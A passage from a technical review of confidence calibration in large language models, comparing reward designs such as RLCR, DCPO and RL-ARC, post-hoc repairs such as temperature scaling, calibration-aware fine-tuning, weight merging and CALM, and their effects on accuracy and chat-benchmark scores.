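| OpenAI Moderation (safe or unsafe prompts) | 86.5, 4.2 | 88.5, 11.3 | 88.9, 7.6 |
| XSTest (safe or unsafe prompts) | 83.0, 9.0 | 84.6, 15.3 | 85.4, 10.3 |

Across the 12 combinations of model and test, the correction lowered ECE every time and raised accuracy in eight. The largest drop in accuracy was 2.7 points, for the 4-billion-parameter model on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy rose by 0.3 points on average, so these results show no general loss of accuracy.

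The correction can't remove all the overconfidence because its targets are too high on average. If a given kind of reasoning is right with probability $p$ and there are $K$ options, the average target for the chosen letter is $p + (1-p)/K$. With two options and a 60% chance of being right, the model learns to assign 80% to its answer. On OpenAI Moderation, this excess alone would leave an ECE of about 5.6 points at the corrected models' average accuracy, and the measured ECE was 7.6.

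### Do the two objectives conflict?

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* finds a conflict between accuracy and calibration in overconfident models. The paper treats a model's confidence on a question as an average over all the responses the model might give, and assumes that right responses tend to carry higher confidence than wrong ones. Training for accuracy shifts probability towards right responses, which raises average confidence, but calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering that average.

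In symbols, let $R$ be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, let $\phi$ be the confidence attached to the response, and let $\ell$ be the calibration loss. The inner product of the two gradients is

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, \phi),$$

where $c$ is average confidence. Both factors are positive for an overconfident model, so the product is negative and the gradients conflict.

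But the proof holds accuracy fixed when it differentiates the calibration loss, although raising accuracy also narrows the gap. If the loss is the squared gap and both sides can move, the inner product becomes

$$2(c - \bar R)\big[\mathrm{Var}(R) - \mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)\big],$$

where $\bar R$ is the model's accuracy on the question. For an overconfident model, this is negative only if confidence varies more between responses than correctness does. The paper's own GRPO model had a confidence variance of about 0.001 on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam, while the correctness of an answer with a 40% chance of being right has a variance of 0.24. For a model like that, the two objectives agree.

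RLCR's squared error also favors right answers when the model's confidence is above 0.5. At a confidence of 0.95, for example, the penalty is 0.0025 for a right answer and 0.90 for a wrong one. Below 0.5, the squared error favors wrong answers, but the correctness term offsets this.

The paper's experiments are better evidence of interference than its theorem. Its method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), rewards the reasoning and the confidence separately, and each reward trains only the corresponding tokens. The reasoning reward is the usual one for correctness. The confidence reward is higher the closer the confidence is to a weighted average of the response's own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of responses to the same question that were right. If five of eight responses are right and the two are weighted equally, the target is 0.81 for a right response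 and 0.31 for a wrong one.

On five mathematics tests, Qwen3 8B averaged 60.8% accuracy with DCPO and 56.5% with RLCR, with similar ECEs of 0.128 and 0.139. Keeping DCPO's targets but no longer separating the rewards lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised ECE to 0.258. Separating the rewards therefore improved both accuracy and calibration, at least in this setup.

How much accuracy RLCR loses depends on the baseline. The correctness-only GRPO model averaged 60.4%, but only 57.4% when the prompt also asked for a confidence. RLCR scored 3.9 points below the first figure and 0.9 below the second. DCPO's model also had to state a confidence, so a model can evidently learn to do so without losing accuracy.

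RLCR lost the most accuracy on the harder tests. Compared with the 60.4% model, it scored 0.2 points lower on MATH-500, 1.1 and 3.4 lower on two AMC contests, and 5.1 and 9.7 lower on two years of AIME. That fits RLCR's weak incentive on hard questions, though this version of GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, which would offset part of the effect. The AIME losses are the least certain because AIME has only 30 problems a year.

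### RL-ARC and the costs side by side

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, kept a single reward but asked the model for two confidences, $c_a$ in its answer and $c_r$ in its reasoning. They start from the RLCR reward and subtract

$$\lambda_{\text{pos}}(c_a - c_r)^2 \ \text{ if the answer is right}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,c_r^2 \ \text{ if it is wrong}.$$

The first penalty discourages high confidence in an answer when the model has low confidence in its reasoning, and the second discourages confidence in reasoning that led to an error. A better answer still always earns more reward on average, but the model no longer maximizes its reward by stating its exact chance of being right. With both weights at 1, the best stated confidence is 0.4 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right and 0.69 for one with an 80% chance. This incentive to understate confidence may partly explain why the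 method does well on unfamiliar questions, where models tend to remain overconfident.

For each study, the table compares in-domain accuracy, in percentage points, with the accuracy from correctness-only training. For *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, the baseline is the model that didn't have to state a confidence.

| Study and setting | RLCR | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues: Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | −0.9 | |
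| Damani and colleagues: Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | −0.2 | |
| *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*: Qwen3 8B, mathematics | −3.9 | DCPO: +0.4 |
| *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*: Qwen3 8B, code | −3.2 | DCPO: +0.1 |
| Lee and Lee: Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | −2.0 | RL-ARC: −0.3 |
| Lee and Lee: Qwen3 8B, mathematics | −0.6 | RL-ARC: −0.5 |
| Lee and Lee: Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | −7.4 | RL-ARC: −2.8 |
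| Lee and Lee: Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | −1.6 | RL-ARC: −1.2 |

RLCR was less accurate than correctness-only training in every row. Many of the differences are too small to mean much alone, but chance is unlikely to make RLCR worse every time. The loss of accuracy seems real, usually small, and larger in some models than others. The later studies may be biased against RLCR because each presents a rival method, but the paper that introduced RLCR also reports lower accuracy.

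The tests also differ. Damani and colleagues' mathematics average covers Big-Math, GSM8K and MATH-500. Lee and Lee added three competition sets, which may explain why they found a loss of 2.0 points instead of 0.2 with the same model and training data.

Despite its smaller loss of accuracy, RL-ARC reduced calibration error (ECE) more than RLCR did. For Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics, ECE was 0.40 after RLVR, 0.22 after RLCR and 0.18 after RL-ARC. For the Llama model, the figures were 0.35, 0.29 and 0.25.

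Outside the training domain, the calibrated rewards often raised accuracy relative to RLVR instead of lowering it. After training on mathematics, Qwen3 8B averaged 47.2% on six tests of other kinds with RLVR, 51.0% with RLCR and 51.6% with RL-ARC. It had scored 51.4% before training, so RLVR worsened its performance on these tests, while the calibrated rewards left it nearly unchanged. Both calibrated rewards also beat RLVR on tests outside the training domain for the Llama model and for the Qwen2.5 model trained on HotpotQA. The exception was Qwen2.5 trained on mathematics, which scored 47.6% with RLVR, 47.3% with RL-ARC and 46.0% with RLCR.

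### Confidence that stays bunched

A calibration reward can lower ECE without making confidence better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Qwen3 8B's ECE fell during RLCR training, but its AUROC did not rise. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a harder test, than on MATH-500, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower. However, AUROC did rise in experiments by Damani and colleagues and by Lee and Lee.

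The cause is the shortage of low confidence ratings that also limits PPO-C. Before this training, three reasoning models each gave a confidence rating below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. The paper proves that training pushes the probability of a rating up or down in proportion to how often the model already gives it.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each question and scores each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then rewrites the confidence stated in each response as the average of that response's score and the share of the 50 that were right, and draws equal numbers of training examples at every confidence level. The model learns to state confidence from all of these examples but learns reasoning only from the right ones, so it can learn to express low confidence without learning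 to reproduce wrong reasoning. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning methods, including RLCR and DCPO, starting from CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination and kept accuracy comparable.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) uses a readout to produce the confidence as a continuous number instead of sampling it. The calibration loss can therefore adjust the model's parameters directly, without passing through a reward. On mathematics and code, this method had the best accuracy and calibration of those compared, which is further evidence that the drop in accuracy seen with RLCR comes from the training method and isn't inherent in calibration.

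## Repairing calibration after preference tuning

A developer who has only a finished chat model can't change the reward used to train it, but can still correct its confidence. The correction that takes the least compute rescales the model's probabilities without changing its weights. The other methods retrain the model or mix its weights with those of its base version.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which largely fixed the RLHF model that Kadavath and colleagues tested, divides a model's raw scores, called logits, by one positive number $\tau$ before converting them to probabilities:

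$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}},$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of option $i$. A temperature above 1 spreads the probabilities out, and one below 1 sharpens them. Suppose a model gives these logits on the multiple-choice version of the Feilden question:

| Option | Logit | Probability at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architect | 5 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Politician | 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
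| Priest | 1 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Engineer | 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The model still answers "architect", but with much less confidence. If $z_i > z_j$, then $z_i/\tau > z_j/\tau$ for every positive $\tau$, so dividing by $\tau$ never changes the order of the options. When confidence comes from option probabilities, a developer can therefore correct it without reducing accuracy.

To choose $\tau$, the developer takes some questions with known answers and minimizes the average of $-\log p$ for the right option. Setting the derivative to zero gives

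$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{y_i}(x_i) \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_j p_j(x_i)\, z_j(x_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the right option for question $x_i$. The average logit of the right options must equal the average that the model's probabilities predict. In an overconfident model the right-hand side is too large, and raising $\tau$ brings it down. But one number can only fix one average. If a model is overconfident about law and underconfident about physics, a shared temperature will leave errors in both.

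Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested preference-tuned versions of four open models on a mix of MMLU, MedMCQA, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge. For each model, they fitted one temperature on questions from the same mix and another on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 general instructions with responses.

| Model | ECE before | Fitted on the same mix: τ, ECE | Fitted on Alpaca: τ, ECE |
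|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu (8B) | 0.178 | 2.18, 0.022 | 0.53, 0.251 |
| Vicuna (7B) | 0.058 | 1.42, 0.029 | 0.85, 0.095 |
| Olmo 2 (7B) | 0.112 | 1.98, 0.059 | 1.48, 0.061 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.335 | 6.44, 0.056 | 2.00, 0.274 |

On matching questions, temperature scaling removed nearly 90% of the Tulu model's calibration error. The temperature fitted on Alpaca was below 1, so it made an overconfident model more confident and raised its ECE by about 40%. The same happened to Vicuna.

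A fitted temperature works better when the test questions are closer in subject to the questions used to fit it. Xiao and colleagues fitted temperatures on MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA and tested them on ARC-Challenge. ECE fell for all four models, though it fell less for Olmo 2 (from 0.133 to 0.116) than for Tulu (from 0.121 to 0.068).

### Stated confidence and sampled text

Temperature scaling works differently on a confidence score that the model writes out. When a model ends its reply with "Confidence: 9", the 9 is usually the most likely token. Dividing the logits by the temperature doesn't change which token is most likely, so a model that always picks the top token still writes 9. Sampling at a higher temperature would produce more 3s and 7s, but mostly by chance rather than because the answer was doubtful.

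A developer could instead rescale the model's stated confidence. A confidence of 0.9 has log-odds of about 2.2, and halving them gives a confidence of 0.75. This can correct the average level of confidence but not bunching, because every 0.9 becomes 0.75 whether the answer was right or wrong.

Raising the temperature can harm sampled text because small changes in the token probabilities compound. Suppose a model writes a 100-token answer and at each token gives 0.99 to good continuations and 0.01 to a bad one. It has a 37% chance of finishing without a bad token. Sampling at $\tau = 2$ lowers the 0.99 to 0.91, and the chance of a clean answer falls below 0.01%. The developer can avoid this by generating text at the usual temperature and rescaling only the confidence. One way is to ask the model whether its finished answer is correct and rescale the logits for "yes" and "no". With only two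 options, rescaling preserves the order of confidences between questions, so AUROC stays the same. AUROC can change slightly when there are more options.

### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao and colleagues retrain the tuned model on multiple-choice questions with known answers. They use two versions of the SFT loss. One trains only the answer $y$, and the other also trains the model to predict the tokens of the question $x$:

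$$\mathcal{L}_{1} = -\log \pi(y \mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{2} = -\Big[\log \pi(y \mid x) + \sum_{t=2}^{T}\log \pi(x^t \mid x^1,\dots,x^{t-1})\Big].$$

$\mathcal{L}_2$ is meant to teach the model more about the subject. Because it also leaves the model overconfident, a calibration term with weight $\lambda$ is added.

The calibration term gets its targets from a binning algorithm. At each pass through the data, the algorithm sorts the training questions into bins by the probability the model gives its top option, and uses the model's accuracy in each bin as the target for that option. Suppose the model gives its top option a probability between 0.9 and 1 on 100 questions and gets 70 right. The target for the top option is 0.7 on all 100, and the other three options share the remaining 0.3, keeping their existing order. The term penalizes the squared difference between these targets and the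 model's current probabilities.

The target is the same for the 70 right answers and the 30 wrong ones, so this term can lower confidence but can't train the model to be less confident in the wrong answers than in the right ones. Xiao and colleagues describe the procedure as an expectation-maximization algorithm, a standard method that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and fitting a model to them. Its convergence guarantee covers only two-option questions with a different penalty, and treats the probabilities as if training could adjust them directly.

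They call training with $\mathcal{L}_1$ calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), and training with $\mathcal{L}_2$ and $\lambda = 1$ regularized CFT. Each run made five passes over 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA. These are the results for the Tulu model:

| Llama 3.1 Tulu (8B) | ECE, mixed questions | Class-wise ECE | Accuracy (%) | ECE, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
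| After DPO | 0.195 | 0.095 | 62.3 | 0.121 | 78.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.113 | 0.034 | 62.3 | 0.068 | 78.1 |
| CFT | 0.024 | 0.058 | 64.1 | 0.069 | 80.0 |
| Regularized CFT | 0.090 | 0.077 | 83.4 | 0.081 | 79.9 |

CFT removed most of the calibration error, and accuracy rose slightly. On the mixed questions, CFT also had a lower ECE than temperature scaling for the other three models, by 0.01 to 0.02. Temperature scaling had the lower class-wise ECE for all four models. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling did better than CFT for Vicuna (0.022 against 0.033) and about equally well for Tulu, while CFT was clearly better for Olmo 2 and Mistral.

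That comparison may overstate CFT's advantage. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, which shares four authors with this paper, used temperature scaling to bring the same Tulu model to an ECE of 0.022 on a similar mix of questions, about as low as CFT reached here. The rankings can also change with the number of bins used to calculate ECE. With fourteen bins instead of ten, temperature scaling's ECE for Olmo 2 on ARC-Challenge drops from 0.116 to 0.027, and CFT's rises from 0.023 to 0.057. Changing the number of bins doesn't normally shift ECE this much.

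CFT as reported has no calibration term, because Xiao and colleagues found that adding one made little difference with $\mathcal{L}_1$. The method that restored calibration is therefore ordinary SFT on the answer letter, and its loss is a proper scoring rule.

Their experiments with different values of $\lambda$ raise further doubts about the calibration term. These are the Tulu model's results with $\mathcal{L}_2$ on the mixed questions:

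| Weight of the calibration term | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6 | 0.088 |
| 0.4 | 84.1 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 83.4 | 0.090 |
| 1.8 | 43.7 | 0.018 |
| Calibration term alone | 24.8 | 0.000 |

At $\lambda = 1$, the calibration term lowered accuracy by six points and didn't lower ECE. Olmo 2 and Mistral lost three and eight points of accuracy, respectively, and their ECE didn't improve either. Only Vicuna's ECE improved, from 0.122 to 0.047, but its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. With the calibration term alone, all four models had almost perfect ECEs, but their accuracy ended up near 25%, the level of random guessing.

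Under $\mathcal{L}_2$, accuracy on the mixed questions rose by 21 points even with the calibration term, but accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose by less than two. What the model learned from 3,000 questions helped almost only on questions from the same sources. Near-duplicates in the training and test sets would produce this pattern, but so could other similarities between them.

### The accuracy threshold

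Xiao and colleagues explain these results with a theory about when calibration is free. They define a target model as the most accurate model with no calibration error:

$$\max_\theta \ \text{ACC}(\pi_\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{ECE}(\pi_\theta) = 0.$$

Let $a^*$ be its accuracy. A model with accuracy below $a^*$ is in the "calibratable regime", where it can reach zero ECE without losing accuracy, while a model above $a^*$ is in the "non-calibratable regime", where some calibration error must remain.

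The theory also bounds the size of the error, because class-wise ECE provably can't exceed the average distance between a model's option probabilities and the target model's. For any accuracy $a$, some model with that accuracy has a distance of at most $2|a^* - a|$. If $a^*$ is 60%, a model with 50% accuracy can be perfectly calibrated. A model with 70% accuracy can't be, but its error can be 0.2 or less, although a badly trained model may have a larger error.

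On this account, the four preference-tuned models started below the threshold, so CFT could calibrate them without loss. The heavier training with $\mathcal{L}_2$ then pushed them above it.

The statement about models above the threshold is true by definition. If a model with more than $a^*$ accuracy had no calibration error, it would itself be the target model, and $a^*$ would be higher. So the theory can't predict anything until somebody measures $a^*$. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that finding the threshold for a given architecture is an open problem, and they expect it to move as models improve. In practice they infer a model's regime from whether calibrating it reduced its accuracy, which is what the regime should predict.

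A deeper problem is that $a^*$ is simply the highest accuracy any model can attain, because a perfectly calibrated model can match the accuracy of any other. Suppose that when a model answers B, the right answer is B 83% of the time, A 7%, C 6% and D 4%. The model could report exactly those probabilities every time it answers B, and do the same for the other letters with their own frequencies. Its probabilities would then be perfectly calibrated for every option, and its answers wouldn't change. If some other letter were right more often than B, switching to that letter would make the model more accurate.

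This argument assumes that a model can represent any set of probabilities, as do the theory's own bounds. The definition requires only zero ECE, so the resulting confidences satisfy it even though they might be uninformative about individual questions. Real training may still trade accuracy for calibration, as the experiments with $\lambda$ show, but that trade-off comes from the training method, not from a limit on how accurate a calibrated model can be. A simple test would be to apply temperature scaling to the model with 83.4% accuracy. If its ECE fell close to zero, that would show that its accuracy does not prevent calibration.

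Jin and colleagues retested calibration-aware fine-tuning and got much worse results than the original study. ECE on matching questions was between 0.237 and 0.245 for all four models, and the Tulu model's ECE was higher than before the repair, though its accuracy rose to 71.7%. They included a calibration term and used a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, twenty times the original. At that rate, five passes over a few thousand questions may let a model memorize the answers and become almost certain of them, and that overconfidence may then carry over to new questions. SFT evidently tends to calibrate a model only if training stops before this happens. Accuracy alone doesn't determine calibration, since the Tulu model had a far lower ECE at 83.4% accuracy in the original study than at 71.7% in the retest.

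### Merging base and tuned weights

A base model is usually well calibrated and its tuned version isn't, so Hu and colleagues tried models in between. In its simplest form, merging takes a weighted average of each parameter:

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the tuned model's share of the merge. A parameter that is 0.20 in the base model and 0.30 in the tuned one becomes 0.25 in an equal merge. The main experiments use spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but the straight line gave nearly the same results. Merging needs no training, labelled questions or graphics processor, but it does need both sets of weights, so it mostly suits open models.

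For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the merges worked like this:

| Tuned model's share | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro ECE | Following explicit instructions (%) | Hardest competition mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 49.4 | 0.037 | 20.3 | 24.9 |
| 0.5 | 51.9 | 0.219 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| 0.8 | 50.6 | 0.312 | 75.6 | 62.2 |
| 0.9 | 49.8 | 0.341 | 77.6 | 63.1 |
| 1 (tuned model) | 47.8 | 0.478 | 80.6 | 63.1 |

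The equal merge was more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either parent. All nine merges with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.9 were more accurate than both parents, so the gain didn't depend on a lucky choice of $\lambda$. Calibration recovered only partly, as the equal merge's ECE of 0.219 was less than half the tuned model's but still about six times the base model's.

Most of the improvement came from lower confidence. At $\lambda = 0.9$, ECE was 13.7 points lower than in the tuned model, and higher accuracy explains only two of those points.

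The equal merge lost 29 points on instruction-following. At $\lambda = 0.9$ the loss was only three points. That looks like a good bargain, but other models paid much more for the same 10% share of base weights:

| Model, tuned → merged at 0.9 | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro ECE | Following explicit instructions (%) | Hardest competition mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 39.8 → 41.4 | 0.533 → 0.430 | 77.1 → 76.2 | 55.8 → 55.1 |
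| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 43.1 → 45.0 | 0.451 → 0.277 | 71.4 → 56.8 | 49.0 → 35.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 37.7 → 37.7 | 0.191 → 0.064 | 73.0 → 39.2 | 19.9 → 15.3 |

Merging brought Llama 3.1's calibration on MMLU-Pro almost back to the base model's level, with no loss of accuracy on that test. But the merged model followed instructions only slightly more than half as often as the tuned one. A developer who measured only multiple-choice accuracy and ECE would have missed this drop.

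Hu and colleagues also found that safety fell on ToxiGen, a test built around toxic statements about social groups, scored here so that higher is safer. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 86.4 after tuning and 58.2 at $\lambda = 0.9$, losing about two-thirds of its gain from tuning. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below its own base model's 60.3. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge rose by at most about four points.

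Hu and colleagues argue that merging adds no new risk to the world because anyone can already download the base model. That is a fair point about misuse, but a company choosing a chatbot for its customers would compare the merged model with the tuned one.

They suggest that tuning leaves a model in a narrow valley of the training loss, where it is overconfident, and that merging moves it back towards a broader one. They don't offer a formal theory of why a merged model should outperform both of the models it combines. Overconfidence does seem to increase along the direction in weight space from the original model to the tuned one. When they continued past the tuned 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to $\lambda = 1.1$, its ECE on MMLU-Pro rose from 0.533 to 0.548 and its accuracy fell from 39.8% to 38.4%. By $\lambda = 2$, accuracy had fallen to 11.6%.

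### Fine-tuning on the model's own answers

SFT can also damage a chat model by replacing its way of reasoning. When Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on the solutions supplied with GSM8K, its accuracy on that test dropped from 92.5% to 83.1%. The model had already been through reinforcement learning, and the reasoning in those solutions differed from its own.

Their remedy was self-distillation, which trains the model on its own successful outputs. For each arithmetic problem, they sampled solutions until one reached the right answer, then trained on it. For trivia questions, they sampled until an answer matched the reference answer. Accuracy on GSM8K then rose to 94.6%.

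To calibrate P(True), they also collected right and wrong answers from the model and trained it to reply "yes" or "no" when asked whether each was correct. This trains confidence directly with a proper scoring rule. The four classification tasks in the training set used the datasets' own labels. The full set had 35,000 examples, and training took 1,600 steps of 32 examples each.

This was the run that calibrated Qwen3 4B much better than GRPO or DPO did. For trivia questions answered without documents, Xie and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence and split them into ten equal groups. In the fifth-lowest group, the released model had an average confidence of 1.00 and was right 45% of the time. After training, the corresponding group had a confidence of 0.46 and was right 44% of the time.

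Retraining raised AUROC on the same questions from 0.83 to 0.91, which temperature scaling couldn't have done. The model learned to better distinguish its wrong answers from its correct ones.

Accuracy rose by almost four points on average, but the gain came mainly from the classification tasks, including 11.7 points on HellaSwag, where the model had learned from labelled examples of the same task. Trivia accuracy fell from 54.2% to 52.5% without documents and from 72.7% to 72.3% with them. All seven tests used tasks from the training set, so the experiment doesn't show whether the better calibration would carry over to other subjects.

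### Bilevel calibration

Because fitted temperatures transfer so badly, Jin and colleagues tried to build the adjustment into training. Their method, CALM (calibration for large models via bilevel optimization), gives each token $y$ in the vocabulary its own temperature $\tau_y$ and a shift $l_y$:

$$f(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_y/\tau_y + l_y)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau_j + l_j)}.$$

Training works at two levels. The lower level is ordinary SFT, which adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to fit the training answers. The upper level adjusts the temperatures and shifts so that predictions on a separate set of prompts $V$ are as spread out as possible:

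$$\max_{\tau,\, l}\ \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x \in V} H\big(f(\cdot \mid x)\big) \quad \text{subject to } \theta \text{ minimizing the SFT loss for those } \tau \text{ and } l.$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability. With four options, it is 0.17 when one option has probability 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each, and 1.39 when all four have 0.25. It can be computed without knowing the right answers.

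Solving this exactly would require second derivatives for billions of parameters. CALM instead takes 20 SFT steps on a copy of the model to estimate how far the current weights are from fitting the training answers well. It then updates the weights in a direction that raises entropy while closing that gap.

A uniform guess maximizes the entropy objective, so the objective doesn't identify the right level of confidence. How far the model moves depends on settings such as the learning rates. Jin and colleagues tried a grid of learning rates and kept the setting with the lowest ECE among those that preserved at least 80% of the original accuracy. The ECEs they list for the chosen settings exactly match the published test results, which suggests that they used the test questions to choose the settings. If so, the method did use labels from the target subject.

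This table compares the models before and after training on Alpaca, using the same multiple-choice test as earlier. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then ECE.

| Model | Before | Calibration-aware fine-tuning | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu (8B) | 66.8, 0.178 | 64.1, 0.171 | 64.5, 0.105 |
| Vicuna (7B) | 44.7, 0.058 | 42.2, 0.175 | 45.0, 0.038 |
| Olmo 2 (7B) | 59.7, 0.112 | 62.5, 0.181 | 59.0, 0.088 |
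| Mistral (7B) | 59.8, 0.335 | 49.3, 0.204 | 51.6, 0.082 |

CALM lowered ECE in every model, but Mistral lost more than eight points of accuracy, which doesn't fit well with the paper's description of accuracy as preserved. ECE also varied widely across three random seeds for two models, averaging 0.110 for Tulu (standard deviation 0.085) and 0.149 for Mistral (standard deviation 0.121). Tulu's accuracy averaged 61.9%, almost five points below the original.

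The loss of accuracy on Mistral is linked to the per-token adjustments. When Jin and colleagues replaced them with a single temperature and shift, accuracy stayed at 59.9% but ECE was 0.314. Separate temperatures give more control over confidence, but they can reorder the options and so change the model's answers, which a shared temperature can't do.

When the training questions matched the test, plain temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than CALM for all four models. CALM improved accuracy by 1 to 2.5 points in that setting but barely changed Tulu's ECE (0.175).

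CALM also works on free-text answers. Jin and colleagues trained on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and tested on 300 questions from TriviaQA. They measured confidence by the agreement among 20 sampled answers to each question. Average ECE across the four models fell from 0.085 to 0.067 without a notable loss of accuracy. With only 300 test questions, chance could account for much of this drop.

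### Access, compute and results

The table gives one representative result for each repair. The studies used different models and questions, so the ECE columns don't rank the methods.

| Repair and test | What the developer needs | Compute | ECE | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling: Tulu, matching questions (Jin and colleagues) | Option probabilities, labelled questions | Under a minute | 0.178 → 0.022 | 0 |
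| CFT: Tulu, matching questions (Xiao and colleagues) | Model weights, 3,000 labelled questions | Five passes on two A100 processors | 0.195 → 0.024 | +1.8 |
| Regularized CFT: Tulu, matching questions (Xiao and colleagues) | The same | The same | 0.195 → 0.090 | +21.1 |
| Merging at 0.9: Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro (Hu and colleagues) | Base and tuned weights | No training | 0.478 → 0.341 | +2.0 |
| SFT with self-distillation: Qwen3 4B, seven training tasks (Xie and colleagues) | Model weights, 35,000 examples with known answers | 1,600 training steps, plus sampling | 0.163 → 0.034 | +3.8 |
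| CALM: Tulu, trained on Alpaca (Jin and colleagues) | Model weights, general instruction data | About two hours on one A100 | 0.178 → 0.105 | −2.4 |

Temperature scaling is the sensible method to try first for multiple-choice questions on a known subject. It takes very little compute, can't change which answer the model picks, and did as well as retraining in the best-matched test.

Retraining makes more sense when the confidence is uninformative. Of these studies, only Xie and colleagues' reports AUROC, so it isn't clear whether CFT, merging or CALM makes confidence more informative or only lowers it.

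Accuracy fell most clearly when models were fine-tuned on general instructions and then tested on exam questions. SFT on labelled questions from the subject being tested mostly raised accuracy, but giving the calibration term too much weight lowered it. Merging avoided both problems on multiple-choice tests, but some merged models became much worse at following instructions.

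## Whether conversation quality survives

Accuracy tests aren't enough to measure conversation quality. The merged Llama model kept its exam accuracy but lost nearly half its ability to follow instructions. A plan for a week in Lisbon can also be dull, too long or irrelevant without containing an error. Researchers look for this kind of damage with benchmarks scored by an LLM judge.

### How an LLM judge scores a chat model

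MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up that builds on the model's first reply. The judge grades every reply from 1 to 10, and the model's score is the average. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, mostly technical problems. The judge compares the tested model's answer with one from a fixed reference model and picks the better one, so the score is a win rate. AlpacaEval works the same way on 805 more general instructions.

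Leng and colleagues note that Arena-Hard agrees better with human rankings than MT-Bench does. Xiao and colleagues report that AlpacaEval's developers checked its judge against 20,000 human preferences. They also warn that the judge favors long answers and may favor models fine-tuned from its own base model.

These tests date from 2023 and 2024, which makes them old by late 2026. Their usual judges and reference models are versions of GPT-4, and a second version of Arena-Hard was already available in 2025. The tests can still compare two versions of one small model, because both versions answer the same prompts and the same judge scores them. But they are weak evidence about how a correction would affect a current commercial assistant.

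### Chat scores after correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues ran MT-Bench and Arena-Hard on the models from their PPO experiments. The control is the run in which they asked for confidence ratings but kept the uncorrected reward model.

| Training | Llama 3 8B: MT-Bench | Mistral 7B: MT-Bench | Llama 3 8B: Arena-Hard (%) | Mistral 7B: Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.34 | 7.65 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
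| Plain PPO | 8.00 | 7.84 | 14.6 | 10.5 |
| Control | 7.81 | 7.83 | 13.4 | 11.7 |
| PPO-M | 8.05 | 7.95 | 14.1 | 9.9 |
| PPO-C | 7.87 | 7.92 | 13.7 | 11.4 |

On Llama, plain PPO raised both scores well above the SFT model's, and the corrected models kept most of that gain. Of the 4.6 points that PPO added on Arena-Hard, PPO-M kept 4.1 and PPO-C kept 3.7. Mistral is a weaker test because PPO added only 1.3 points there, which left little gain for a correction to reverse.

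The DPO experiments started from larger gains. Here the control continued ordinary DPO on the same pairs without ratings.

| Training | Llama 3 8B: MT-Bench | Mistral 7B: MT-Bench | Llama 3 8B: Arena-Hard (%) | Mistral 7B: Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.44 | 7.65 | 3.1 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 7.67 | 7.83 | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Control | 7.52 | 7.83 | 15.2 | 14.3 |
| CDPO | 7.68 | 7.85 | 14.7 | 15.9 |

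CDPO raised Mistral's Arena-Hard score by 2.5 points and lowered Llama's by 1.2. Leng and colleagues report the Llama result only in the appendix, where they acknowledge a slight degradation and suggest that the settings or the dataset may have caused it. The control lost 0.7 points, so more than half of the drop may come from the extra training data rather than the confidence terms.

### What a steady score can rule out

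None of these scores has an error bar. A win rate of 14.6% on 500 prompts is about 73 wins, and the choice of prompts alone gives it a rough margin of three points either way:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.146 \times 0.854}{500}} \approx 0.031.$$

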